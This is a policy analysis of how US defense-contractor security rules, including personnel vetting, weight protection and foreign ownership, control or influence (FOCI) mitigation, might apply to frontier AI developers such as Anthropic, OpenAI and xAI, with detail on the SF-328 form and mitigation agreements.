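If the government combined these demands with the duties in the NISPOM rule, a frontier developer might face roughly the requirements in the table below. No single proposal contains all of them, and the last two rows follow from the contractor program itself.

| Area | Duty for the developer | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Federal vetting for everyone who can reach the weights or key training methods | Arnold; Nevo |
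| Insider threats | Continuous vetting, yearly training and monitoring of access | ClearanceJobs; Arnold |
| Weights | Storage on isolated, audited systems that no one person can copy from or change alone | Nevo |
| Secrecy | Treatment of high-risk models and the methods behind them as state secrets | Arnold |
| Inspection | Government audits and regular simulated attacks, with orders to fix what they expose | Nevo; Arnold |
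| Managers and directors | Clearance, or formal exclusion from protected information | The NISPOM rule |
| Foreign owners | Disclosure of foreign interests, and limits on what those owners can see or decide | The NISPOM rule |

Nevo and Arnold wrote a good deal about machines and employees but almost nothing about investors or boards. The contractor program vets investors and boards, so a regime modeled on it would almost certainly have to address them too.

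A compulsory version would also change what happens to a company that fails the ownership test. Today a firm with too much foreign influence goes without classified contracts and carries on with its other business. If the duties applied to every developer above some level of capability, the government would have to respond to a failure by making the company restructure its ownership, stopping it from training the model, or granting an exception and accepting the risk.

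## The case for voluntary help or narrower rules

Some critics of compulsory security duties want officials to help only the companies that ask. Others accept that AI developers may need rules but think the contractor program is the wrong model for them.

### Help for companies that want it

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued in a blog post on low-cost measures that the government has information about foreign hackers that companies cannot easily get, and can share much of it without a new law. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share, but agencies could still teach developers what they have learned from running secure facilities. Companies could help the agencies in return. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, already monitor attackers together and could share what they see.

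A second argument is that a rule written now might require the wrong things, because nobody has a settled method for protecting model weights in heavy use. CSET argued that working out best practices first would show which requirements are feasible. It did not oppose legislation, and thought Congress might have to make companies disclose how they manage risks.

President Trump adopted much of this approach on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The aim is to protect the most advanced American AI from threats that include malicious distillation. The agencies may offer:

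- intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a company's systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint research on security problems that companies cannot solve alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that which the government gives to defense suppliers.

Vetting would be the biggest change for a developer outside the contractor program. Such a developer currently needs a sponsor and a facility clearance before the government will vet its staff, and Section 4(c) requires neither. It also does not require companies to disclose their investors or clear their directors, so foreign shareholders would lose nothing. But it does not specify what officials could tell a company about an employee, or what the company would then have to do.

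Section 3(b) of the same memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no vendor may be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz gave separate assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In the view of Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, the government cannot build frontier models itself and so is creating leverage over the companies that can. Refusing security help would not seem to breach any of the memorandum's policies, but a company with large federal contracts might still hesitate to refuse.

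### After the deadline

The 120-day period ended on October 3. Public reporting does not establish whether the agencies had formed the partnerships by then, or with whom.

The next day Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which Nevo wanted to give a large role, had no visible part in it. Later that month the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. The NSA's contribution came from its Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently a new name for the center that section 4(c) put in charge of the partnerships. But the advice was for organizations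 in general, whereas section 4(c) promises help to particular developers.

The lack of announcements is only weak evidence of failure, because the administration has kept other work with AI companies quiet. In August the NSA's deputy director would not say which developers had joined a voluntary program for testing models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether voluntary help works.

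The administration has been more open about a different voluntary arrangement, a four-point accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House on September 29. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as keeping the industry under self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that by December 31 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

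The auditors have no deadline. The commitments mainly concern model safety, so a company might meet them while guarding its weights poorly. They give directors a role but do not address the directors' citizenship or foreign ties.

### RAND's four models

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of these choices. It develops four models for governing AI security, based on 17 interviews and a review of how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care.

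| Model | How it would work | What happens to a company that falls short | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standard | Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, which inspects every developer of high-risk models and tests its defenses | Penalties, public disclosure or suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business meet security standards, and outside assessors check them | Loss of the authorization | Medium | Medium |
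| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and lists certified companies in a public registry | Loss of certification, and publicity | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Companies choose their own practices, and agencies share intelligence and expertise | Nothing | Low | Low |

The contractor program most resembles authorization for federal use. In both, a company accepts security duties in return for government work and can avoid them by not taking that work. But DCSA's own staff inspect cleared contractors, while RAND's model relies on outside assessors. RAND's summary of the model also includes no test of foreign ownership and no clearance for directors. A government that wanted those checks on every frontier developer would have to add them to the enforced standard.

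Section 4(c) is close to the last model in the table, which RAND rated lowest for security. But the ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to conclude which existing regimes produce the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current AI lab employees.

Their case studies give firmer evidence that voluntary promises can fail. For years NERC, an industry body, ran a voluntary scheme to keep the North American electric grid reliable and secure, but some companies did not fully follow it. NERC then pressed for enforcement powers, which Congress granted in 2005. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment.

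Those contractors already had a duty to protect the information, so their failure is an argument against unchecked promises but only weak evidence about whether government help works. A joint red-team exercise is a kind of check, and probably a better one than a form the company fills in. But under section 4(c), the company can decline the exercise or ignore the results.

Compulsory regimes have failed too, usually because the regulator could not keep up. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and its legal authority to regulate the plants lapsed in 2023. The Department of Health and Human Services cut its staff for investigating medical privacy breaches by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. An AI regulator that fell ten years behind would be enforcing rules written for obsolete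 systems.

### Why the contractor program might be the wrong model

The people who supply this second case were mostly writing about other policies, so their arguments fit the contractor program to different degrees.

Mitch and colleagues themselves distinguish the defense contractor program from security rules for nuclear plants, a distinction that counts against copying the program for frontier AI developers. Regulators set security rules for nuclear plants because the owners would not bear all the losses from a disaster and might spend too little on preventing one. The contractor program protects the government's own information when the government extends its operations into private companies. A frontier developer owns its weights, so the argument for regulating it resembles the one for nuclear plants.

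Supporters of mandatory duties mostly concede this, since neither Arnold nor Nevo proposed just extending the program. The objection therefore rules out copying the whole NISPOM rule, but its individual parts could still be considered. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how well those parts work. One security manager found the program's detailed rules easy to follow because they left so little in doubt. Others found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies under such rules start to confuse completing a checklist with being secure.

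Another objection, drawn more from the program's rules than from any one critic, is that those rules may not suit AI developers. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, while AI developers recruit researchers from around the world. A cleared contractor can also restrict its secret work to its government customer, but a developer sells access to its best models worldwide. If strict rules slowed American developers, rivals in China and elsewhere could gain, a risk that Mitch and colleagues also raised.

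A developer could restrict access to a model's weights and still sell the service, because customers who query the model over the internet never hold the weights. Staff pose a harder problem, because Arnold's secrecy rules for training methods could exclude many researchers who never handle the weights.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the administration's classified framework for reviewing frontier models before release. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, but objects that a developer cannot predict whether secret criteria will cover its model or effectively challenge a decision it does not understand. Roughly 100 organizations had early access to restricted models, with no published rules for choosing the organizations. De Mooy expects smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups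 to lose out under such a system because they have no standing to negotiate.

Much of this does not apply to the contractor program. The NISPOM rule is public, companies can dispute a classification, and contractor employees can have a hearing before they permanently lose a clearance. De Mooy also pointed to export controls as a way to combine secrecy with fair notice. The government has long published the technical thresholds at which those controls apply while keeping its assessment methods classified. Arnold's proposed task force could do the same for high-risk models, for instance by publishing an amount of training computation that triggers a review. De Mooy warned, however, that later improvements can make a model more dangerous without crossing such a threshold.

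The worry about incumbents is more serious. Because of the sponsorship rule, a startup without government contacts may never get a facility clearance. A compulsory regime would have to drop that rule, since it could hardly require a clearance that some developers had no way to request. Cost would still be a problem. Mitch and colleagues say that small medical practices struggled with the risk assessments privacy law required because they had no experts on staff. Arnold's plan would largely exempt low-risk models, which would protect most small companies but not one trying to reach the frontier.

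### Leverage over a company's policies

Officials who can revoke a clearance can threaten to do so over matters unrelated to spying. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear concrete. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies, and doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out even a sensible policy on responsible AI.

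In that dispute the Pentagon used its supply chain powers and not the company's facility clearance, and the clearance gave it much less leverage. Under a compulsory regime, a company could need a clearance to train frontier models at all, and the threat to revoke it would be far more powerful than anything in the present program.

Supporters of mandatory duties can reply that officials already have plenty of leverage, much of it informal. In the summer of 2026, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy suspected that developers go along with the nominally voluntary reviews because resisting would be worse for them. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened an NSA effort to slow down AI models to a secret regulatory regime. A law that listed the grounds for revoking a clearance, required written reasons and allowed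 an appeal might leave a developer freer to disagree with the government than it is now.

This is a good reply if Congress has written those limits into the regime. It is much weaker if a president creates the regime by order, as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher proposed for speed. And legal limits protect a company only if officials respect them or courts act quickly. Anthropic waited almost six months for its main victory in the district court, then lost the parallel case on appeal.

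### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about how far to trust the government, which evidence may not resolve. The rest depends on questions that people can investigate:

1. Can officials reliably detect foreign influence over a company, and do limits on what a foreign owner may see or decide work in practice?
2. How much do frontier developers depend on foreign investors and partners, and would those ties fail the contractor program's test?
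3. How much of that risk does the government's screening of foreign investments already cover?
4. Could the directors and executives of AI companies obtain clearances, or stay out of protected matters and still govern the company?
5. How much frontier research depends on people who are not US citizens?
6. Could DCSA vet and inspect AI developers without long delays?
7. How well have cleared contractors kept their secrets from foreign spies?
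8. Which of these duties could the government impose under existing law, and which would need an act of Congress?
9. Have the United Kingdom and Australia found better ways to clear companies with foreign owners and staff?

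## How the government tests and limits foreign ownership and influence

A company that takes foreign money can still qualify for classified work. The Department of Defense states in section 117.11 of the NISPOM rule that the government intends to allow foreign investment consistent with national security. Officials look at how much power a foreign investor, lender or customer has over a company. If they find too much, they negotiate limits on it, often in a mitigation agreement.

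One expert estimates that about 3 percent of 10,000 cleared companies, or roughly 300, operate under such limits, according to the *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the nonprofit research organization MITRE wrote under a government contract. Jones found in *FOCI and the SF-328* that no federal source publishes a national total, so there is no official breakdown by type of agreement either.

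### The legal test

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or worse performance on a classified contract. The power may come from shares, a contract or a say in who joins the board. It may be indirect, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

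One clause of section 117.11 refers to a foreign *government* holding this power, probably because of a drafting error. Read literally, the clause might exempt private investors. However, the parallel rule for all agencies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" in the same place, and DCSA applies its agreements to private shareholders.

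Officials weigh eight factors together:

1. any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
2. any record of enforcement action for transferring technology without authorization
3. the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
4. the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
5. the source, nature and extent of the foreign involvement, including whether the foreign interest holds a majority or a minority
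6. any security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the foreign country
7. whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company
8. anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company.

The factors have no fixed weights, and there is no passing score. A 20 percent stake held by a private fund in an allied country could therefore lead to a different result from the same stake held by a state fund whose government spies on American industry. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito 2025), written by two lawyers who advise foreign investors, describes DCSA's discretion as broad.

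An applicant that DCSA finds to be under FOCI cannot see classified information until it adopts limits that satisfy the agency. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith, provided nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. If the company cannot or will not agree to acceptable limits, DCSA invalidates the clearance, and if no limits would remove the danger, DCSA revokes it. The company can appeal a FOCI finding.

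A cleared company must also tell DCSA when it *starts* negotiating a merger with or sale to a foreign buyer, and must submit a plan for dealing with the foreign influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk, may examine the same deal in a separate review.

### The disclosure form

DCSA learns about foreign ties mainly from Standard Form 328, which has nine yes-or-no questions. The table follows the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The government revised the form again in February 2026, according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), but Jones describes the newer version as also having nine questions and the same main thresholds.

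| Question | Subject | When the company must answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign shareholders | A foreign person owns, directly or indirectly, 5 percent or more of any class of shares or of the total capital commitment |
| 2 | Holdings abroad | The company owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business, directly or through subsidiaries or affiliates |
| 3 | Foreign managers | A foreign person sits on the board or holds a management position |
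| 4 | Power over the company | A foreign person could control the choice of directors or managers, or direct any company decision, even without ever having done so |
| 5 | Contracts | The company has any contract, grant, side letter or other arrangement with a foreign person |
| 6 | Debt | The company has any debt or other obligation to a foreign person |
| 7 | Revenue | In the last fiscal year, 5 percent or more of revenue or net income came from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all foreign persons together |
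| 8 | Shared managers | A director or manager also holds a position with a foreign person, or serves as its consultant or representative |
| 9 | Anything else | Other information suggests that a foreign person could gain access to government information or harm government contracts |

A "foreign person" includes any business that a foreign person controls or could control, so an investment fund registered in Delaware may count. If several investors from one country, or several affiliated investors, together hold 5 percent or more, the company must identify each of them, even those with small holdings.

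Nominee shares are registered to someone other than their real owner, often a broker. If 5 percent or more of a company's voting shares are held this way, or in any other way that hides the owner, the company must identify every foreign institution that holds 5 percent or more. It must also disclose whether any investor has tried to influence management appointments or company strategy, even if the attempt failed.

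Question 6 covers foreign debt of any amount, including loans from an American bank owned by a foreign group. The company must disclose what it has pledged as collateral and whether any loan term would let outsiders take over its operations. For convertible debt, which a lender can exchange for shares, it must state how much of the company the lender would own after the exchange.

The 2025 revision made question 7 stricter by cutting the threshold for combined foreign revenue from 30 percent to 15 percent, according to Mondaq's *Dealmakers on Notice*. For question 8, each person with a foreign role must disclose what share of their working time the role takes and how many visits a year it involves on average.

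Question 5 is the broadest. It covers suppliers, resellers, technology-sharing deals and visa sponsorships, so almost any company that sells software worldwide will answer yes. The company does not have to ask every customer's nationality, but it must make reasonable efforts to know whom it deals with. It can summarize a large number of minor arrangements by country if they have nothing to do with defense or nuclear work and bring in under 5 percent of gross income. But it must always name the foreign suppliers it uses for government work, and any foreign firms that provide services such as recruiting, accounting or information technology.

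A yes answer leads to a review of the risk and does not disqualify the company. A company that answers falsely can lose its clearance, and knowingly lying on the form is a federal crime. But an honest company can only report what it knows, and it may know little about who has invested in its investors. Companies told MITRE that this information was particularly hard to get from venture capital firms. Companies commonly asked their investors to speak to DCSA directly, which delayed the form further. One interviewee said that many DCSA inspectors lacked the training to assess modern venture capital ownership.

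The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. MITRE's respondents reported an average of 138 hours, with a range of 3 to 300, and an average of about 40 weeks between submission and final approval. The respondents were a small group of companies and advisers with FOCI experience, and they had reason to emphasize the burden. The two estimates of completion time could both be accurate, because the official average covers every filer, including those with almost nothing to declare.

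Companies must update the form after a "material change" in their foreign ties, but it is unclear what counts as one. The government canceled its letter explaining the term in 2021 and had not replaced it when MITRE did its study. Some companies still relied on the canceled letter, which remained on DCSA's website. A large manufacturer that often switches foreign suppliers could therefore misjudge which changes to report.

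### Five ways to limit a foreign owner

If the foreign influence comes from ownership, DCSA usually chooses among five standard arrangements. The table lists them from least to most restrictive and draws on the NISPOM rule and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*. An *outside director* is a cleared US citizen with no ties to the company or its foreign owner, who joins the board to protect classified work. *Proscribed information* is information in especially sensitive categories, including everything marked Top Secret.

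| Arrangement | When it applies | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner keeps | What the company cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | No one for the owner | Its shares | No extra limit |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat, but the company remains under US control | The owner's representative and at least one outside director | A voice on the board | No extra limit |
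| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | A voice in business decisions, without a board majority | Proscribed information, unless the government approves access or an exemption applies |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Legal title, the financial benefit and a veto over a few major decisions | No extra limit |
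| Voting trust | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The financial benefit and the same veto | No extra limit |

A board resolution is appropriate, in DCSA's example, when a British national owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock and cannot appoint a director. In the resolution, the board names the shareholder, describes the shares, and certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information and will not get it. The board confirms every year that the resolution still works.

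*DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) also lists a *special* board resolution, for minority holdings where the risk comes from company operations and influence. MITRE's interviewees expected it to become the most common arrangement in 2026. Extra rights can lead to a stricter arrangement even for a small investor, and Brower and Capito give a veto over board decisions as an example.

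If a Danish corporation owned 25 percent of a company's stock and had the right to appoint a director, the company would need a security control agreement. The Danish representative could discuss the company's products and finances with the rest of the board but would have no access to classified information.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner still holds and votes its shares, while the outside directors monitor its decisions. Kitzman says these directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The owner cannot order the company to do most things, as a parent company normally could, but DCSA's template lets it block a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of nearly all the company's assets.

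A proxy agreement removes the foreign owner from management altogether. The proxy holders, US citizens approved by the government, vote the foreign-owned shares as they think best. They need the owner's consent only to sell the company or a large part of it, pledge its assets or stock, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. The company must have the structure and finances to survive as an independent business, which would be hard for a subsidiary that relied on its parent's technology.

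A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees. Either arrangement can neutralize control by a foreign government as well as by a private owner. Proxy agreements, voting trusts and special security agreements all expire after five years.

The owner can keep a voice in the business only if it accepts restrictions on what the company can see. Jones described the arrangements harshest on the owner as "gentlest on the company's classified work". The reasoning is that once the proxy holders or trustees are in control, the owner can no longer reach the secrets through the company's management.

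DCSA can combine these arrangements. In exceptional cases, it can grant a limited clearance to a company that cannot or will not accept any of them. The clearance covers one narrowly defined contract, and the contracting agency must show that the company's access is essential. Normally, the United States must also have an industrial security agreement with the owner's country. A company owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot use a limited clearance to access proscribed information.

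Owners can also reduce how much of their business an agreement covers. Brower and Capito suggest putting the classified work in a lower-level subsidiary, so that the agreement limits the owner only there and the owner can run the rest normally. This works only if the subsidiary can largely support itself. If a frontier developer did this, the subsidiary might hold the government's copy of a model while the original weights stayed in the part of the business that the agreement did not cover.

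### National interest determinations

Proscribed information has five categories. Besides Top Secret, they are:

- communications security material, such as encryption keys
- Restricted Data, which is nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act
- special access programs, which have tighter controls than their classification level alone requires
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence.

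A company under a special security agreement can normally see this information only after a national interest determination, a formal finding that its access is consistent with US national security. DCSA makes the finding for the contractors it oversees. Access to three of the categories also requires the consent of the agency that controls them: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information, the Energy Department for Restricted Data, and the NSA for communications security.

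The controlling agency has 30 days to reply, but it can ask for more information and take longer. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and the company cannot see that category. DCSA then considers whether the same reasons justify a stricter agreement or raise doubts about the clearance. Because DCSA may take up to 30 days for its own finding, Jones calculates a minimum wait of 60 days when a second agency is involved.

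An approval can cover one contract, a whole program or all future access to the category. The company does not need a new approval to renew the same contract or the special security agreement. The government can reconsider an approval if the company's foreign ties change, if a threat assessment finds a new risk, or if the company's security record falls below satisfactory.

Section 842 of the 2019 defense authorization act exempts some allied owners from this process. According to Jones, it covers a US subsidiary under a special security agreement if its ultimate parent and every company in between are in the "national technology and industrial base", a group of countries that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. A British group that owned its US subsidiary through a company outside the base would not qualify. A qualifying subsidiary skips only the determination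 and still needs the special security agreement and its outside directors.

### Outside directors and the security committee

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold clearances at the same level as the company's. They cannot have had earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA's guidance applies this rule to their immediate families too, according to Jones, and the agency may also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on.

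Brower and Capito explain that outside directors, unlike ordinary directors, must put US national security first and the interests of the company and its shareholders second. An owner whose subsidiary is doing badly may therefore have few ways to intervene. It usually has to notify the government before removing an outside director, who can then complain that the owner is trying to gain improper control.

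Companies in MITRE's study complained that outside directors had too little authority. DCSA had to approve fairly minor matters, such as linking to the parent's website or holding a joint marketing event. One company waited 19 months for a revised proxy agreement whose changes were mostly administrative. In some arrangements, the outside director was only an adviser with no vote.

The two complaints are compatible because an outside director can resist the owner but still have to refer many decisions to DCSA. MITRE recommended letting the directors make more low-risk decisions themselves and report them afterwards, which would save time but make the government more dependent on their judgment.

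Every arrangement stricter than a board resolution requires a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with directors who are cleared company officers. They make sure the company follows the security rules, and they report violations. The facility security officer advises the committee, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer.

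The chair sends DCSA a yearly report on any breaches of the agreement, deliberate or accidental, and any changes in ownership or key managers. DCSA also meets with the committee at least once a year. GAO found that DCSA's guidance lists among its key risks companies under FOCI that go more than 18 months without a security review. About 45 percent of the facilities under FOCI are in the Mid-Atlantic, one of the agency's four regions.

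This evidence doesn't show how often mitigation agreements stop a foreign owner from obtaining secrets, though there is much better evidence on what they cost. MITRE's interviewees said that companies with these agreements often earn higher security ratings than others, but MITRE advised DCSA to check this before using it in training. MITRE also recommended funding a study of how well the agreements work, which suggests that the government lacks a good measure of their effectiveness.

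### Visits, networks and shared services

The company also writes detailed plans for its everyday contact with the foreign group. DCSA treats the agreement as final only after it approves the plans it requires.

Under a special security agreement, the security committee decides how much notice it needs of routine business visits by people from the foreign group. A proxy agreement has no category of routine visits, so even ordinary business meetings get closer scrutiny.

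The *electronic communications plan* covers email, telephone calls and video meetings between the company and its foreign affiliates. It must include a network diagram showing which systems the company shares with the affiliates and which they cannot reach. It must also address firewalls, remote administration and separate email servers where appropriate. Several people MITRE interviewed considered email monitoring redundant because other controls already stopped staff from sending sensitive material. MITRE suggested focusing on technology transfers and using modern software that detects sensitive data leaving a network.

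The *technology control plan* is meant to keep employees and visitors who are not US citizens from seeing information they aren't authorized to see. It can require distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. If a foreign citizen needs controlled information, the plan limits that person to what the government has specifically authorized, for example through an export license. Unlike the electronic communications plan, it would affect a company's foreign researchers even if they had no connection to the foreign owner. The companies MITRE interviewed said the sample plan on DCSA's website dated from 2012.

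An *affiliated operations plan* covers services and business arrangements between the company and the foreign group, such as shared accounting or a joint sales team. DCSA's template prohibits most of these or requires the company to ask first, so Brower and Capito advise owners to negotiate exceptions before they sign. The company generally cannot share an address with its parent or affiliates, and it must submit a plan of the locations if they are nearby.

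These restrictions can remove much of the reason for owning the company. In one case MITRE reported, interim rules barred a company from dealing with its parent to obtain commercial technology, which delayed military use of the technology for more than a year. A foreign investor that wanted only a financial return would lose much less than one that planned to combine the American company's research with its own.

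### Influence without ownership

A company with no foreign shareholders can still be under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). For example, a foreign lender might have the right to take over the company's operations if it misses a payment, or one foreign customer might provide a third of its revenue. Either could strongly influence the company without owning shares or holding a board seat.

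The rule treats foreign loans and foreign customers separately from ownership, because a lender or customer may have no voting rights to take away. A company with a foreign loan could renegotiate the terms, end the agreement or pay off the debt. A company that relies on a foreign customer could reduce its foreign income, find a wider range of buyers, or show that it could survive without the foreign money.

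Other measures change the company's organization. The board can assign particular directors to monitor the foreign relationship, create a special security committee of executives, or pass a special resolution. The company can also separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of the business, physically or in its management structure.

Brower and Capito report that DCSA has paid more attention to commercial relationships in recent years and sets terms for them case by case. This lets the agency deal with unusual arrangements, but makes it harder for companies to know what to expect. An investor with a 25 percent stake can read the standard agreement in advance, but there is no equivalent template for a major foreign customer or technology partner.

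### The proposed extension to unclassified contracts

The government may soon apply the FOCI test to many companies that never handle classified information. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* reports that the Defense Department proposed a rule on May 7, 2026, to carry out section 847 of the 2020 defense authorization act. The rule would cover unclassified defense contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, according to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026).

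The requirements would normally exempt commercial products and services, which might include many sales of AI models. But MITRE points out that a senior official could apply the requirements to such a purchase after finding a risk to national security or sensitive data. A developer could then have to disclose its foreign owners and accept limits on them even if it didn't need a facility clearance.

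In a 2024 summary, DCSA expected the number of companies it processes to rise from 2,500 to 43,000. Its counterintelligence staff reviewed just over 200 companies with foreign influence each year and expected that number to rise to 4,300. The agency planned to increase its analysts from 10 to 80, but each analyst would still have more than twice as many reviews, and the time for each review would fall from 25 days to 12. MITRE's interviewees feared that the extra work would overwhelm the system and delay help for companies that already hold clearances.

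## What the foreign-influence test would ask of AI investors and partners

Foreign investors, several of them government-owned, hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the known stakes are minority holdings that give investors little say over management, so the contractor program's test would usually lead to mild limits on them. The developers' foreign partners, which supply data centers, credit and revenue, are harder to deal with because they can have power over a company without owning any of it.

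### Who owns Anthropic

GIC (2026), the fund that invests Singapore's reserves, announced in February that it and the American firm Coatue had led Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion. GIC had also invested in the previous round. GIC (2026) later announced that it was one of six co-leaders of the next round, Series H. Significant investors in Series H included Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and MGX, a technology fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

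The announcements do not include the size of each fund's holding, but GIC probably owns less than 5 percent of Anthropic. Series G investors together bought about 7.9 percent of the company, so GIC would have needed to supply $19 billion of the $30 billion to get 5 percent in that round. But if Singapore's two state investors together hold 5 percent, Anthropic would have to identify both on Standard Form 328, the program's disclosure form.

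These funds have very little voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust fills four of the seven seats and that the general vote, which the founders can win on their own, decides the other three. A foreign fund could therefore buy a tenth of the ordinary shares and still not be able to elect a director.

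The Defense Department still maintained Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance in March 2026, a month after GIC led the company's Series G funding round. Foreign state money evidently does not rule out a clearance. Whether DCSA attached conditions to this one is not public.

Anthropic's business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but normally no vote. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, and both hold Class N. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven companies bought $26 billion of these shares in a private sale. Six were American (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft), and the only foreign buyer was TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

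Nonvoting shares count for disclosure because the form's 5 percent threshold applies to any class of stock. If Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares made up 30 percent of the company, a foreign partner whose Class N shares amounted to 1.5 percent of the company would own 5 percent of the class, and Anthropic would have to report the holding. Class N shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

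A supplier may have more power over an AI developer through its contract than through its shares. Zinner describes supplier contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but notes that their existence does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. If such a supplier were foreign, DCSA would have to consider this power even if the supplier had never used it.

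### OpenAI, xAI and SpaceX

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, said in February 2026 that a further $30 billion investment would bring its stake in OpenAI to about 13 percent. The stake does not by itself give SoftBank a board seat, because OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit foundation with the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors.

SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, and announced in 2025 that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. That spending would pass the form's 5 percent threshold for a single foreign customer unless OpenAI's yearly revenue exceeded $60 billion. DCSA would then need to consider SoftBank's roles as a shareholder, infrastructure partner and major customer together.

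MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 it joined Qatar's sovereign fund in a $20 billion round for xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, said it had put $3 billion into that round. SpaceX bought xAI the following month, making xAI's investors SpaceX shareholders.

MGX has therefore invested in all three developers. Each company files its own form, and a fund could stay below 5 percent at all of them while learning something from each. In *Dealmakers on Notice*, the law firm Dechert advises foreign investors with information rights or special side agreements to check whether the company must disclose them. Information rights might include regular reports on finances or products. For an AI developer, these rights could matter more than a few percent of the shares.

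SpaceX, which does classified work for the US government, shows how foreign investors can be hard to identify. In March 2025 ProPublica reported that Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor who had raised money to buy SpaceX shares, had testified in a Delaware lawsuit that Chinese investors typically bought in through entities in places such as the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong. ProPublica later reported that he had also testified that some Chinese investors held shares directly.

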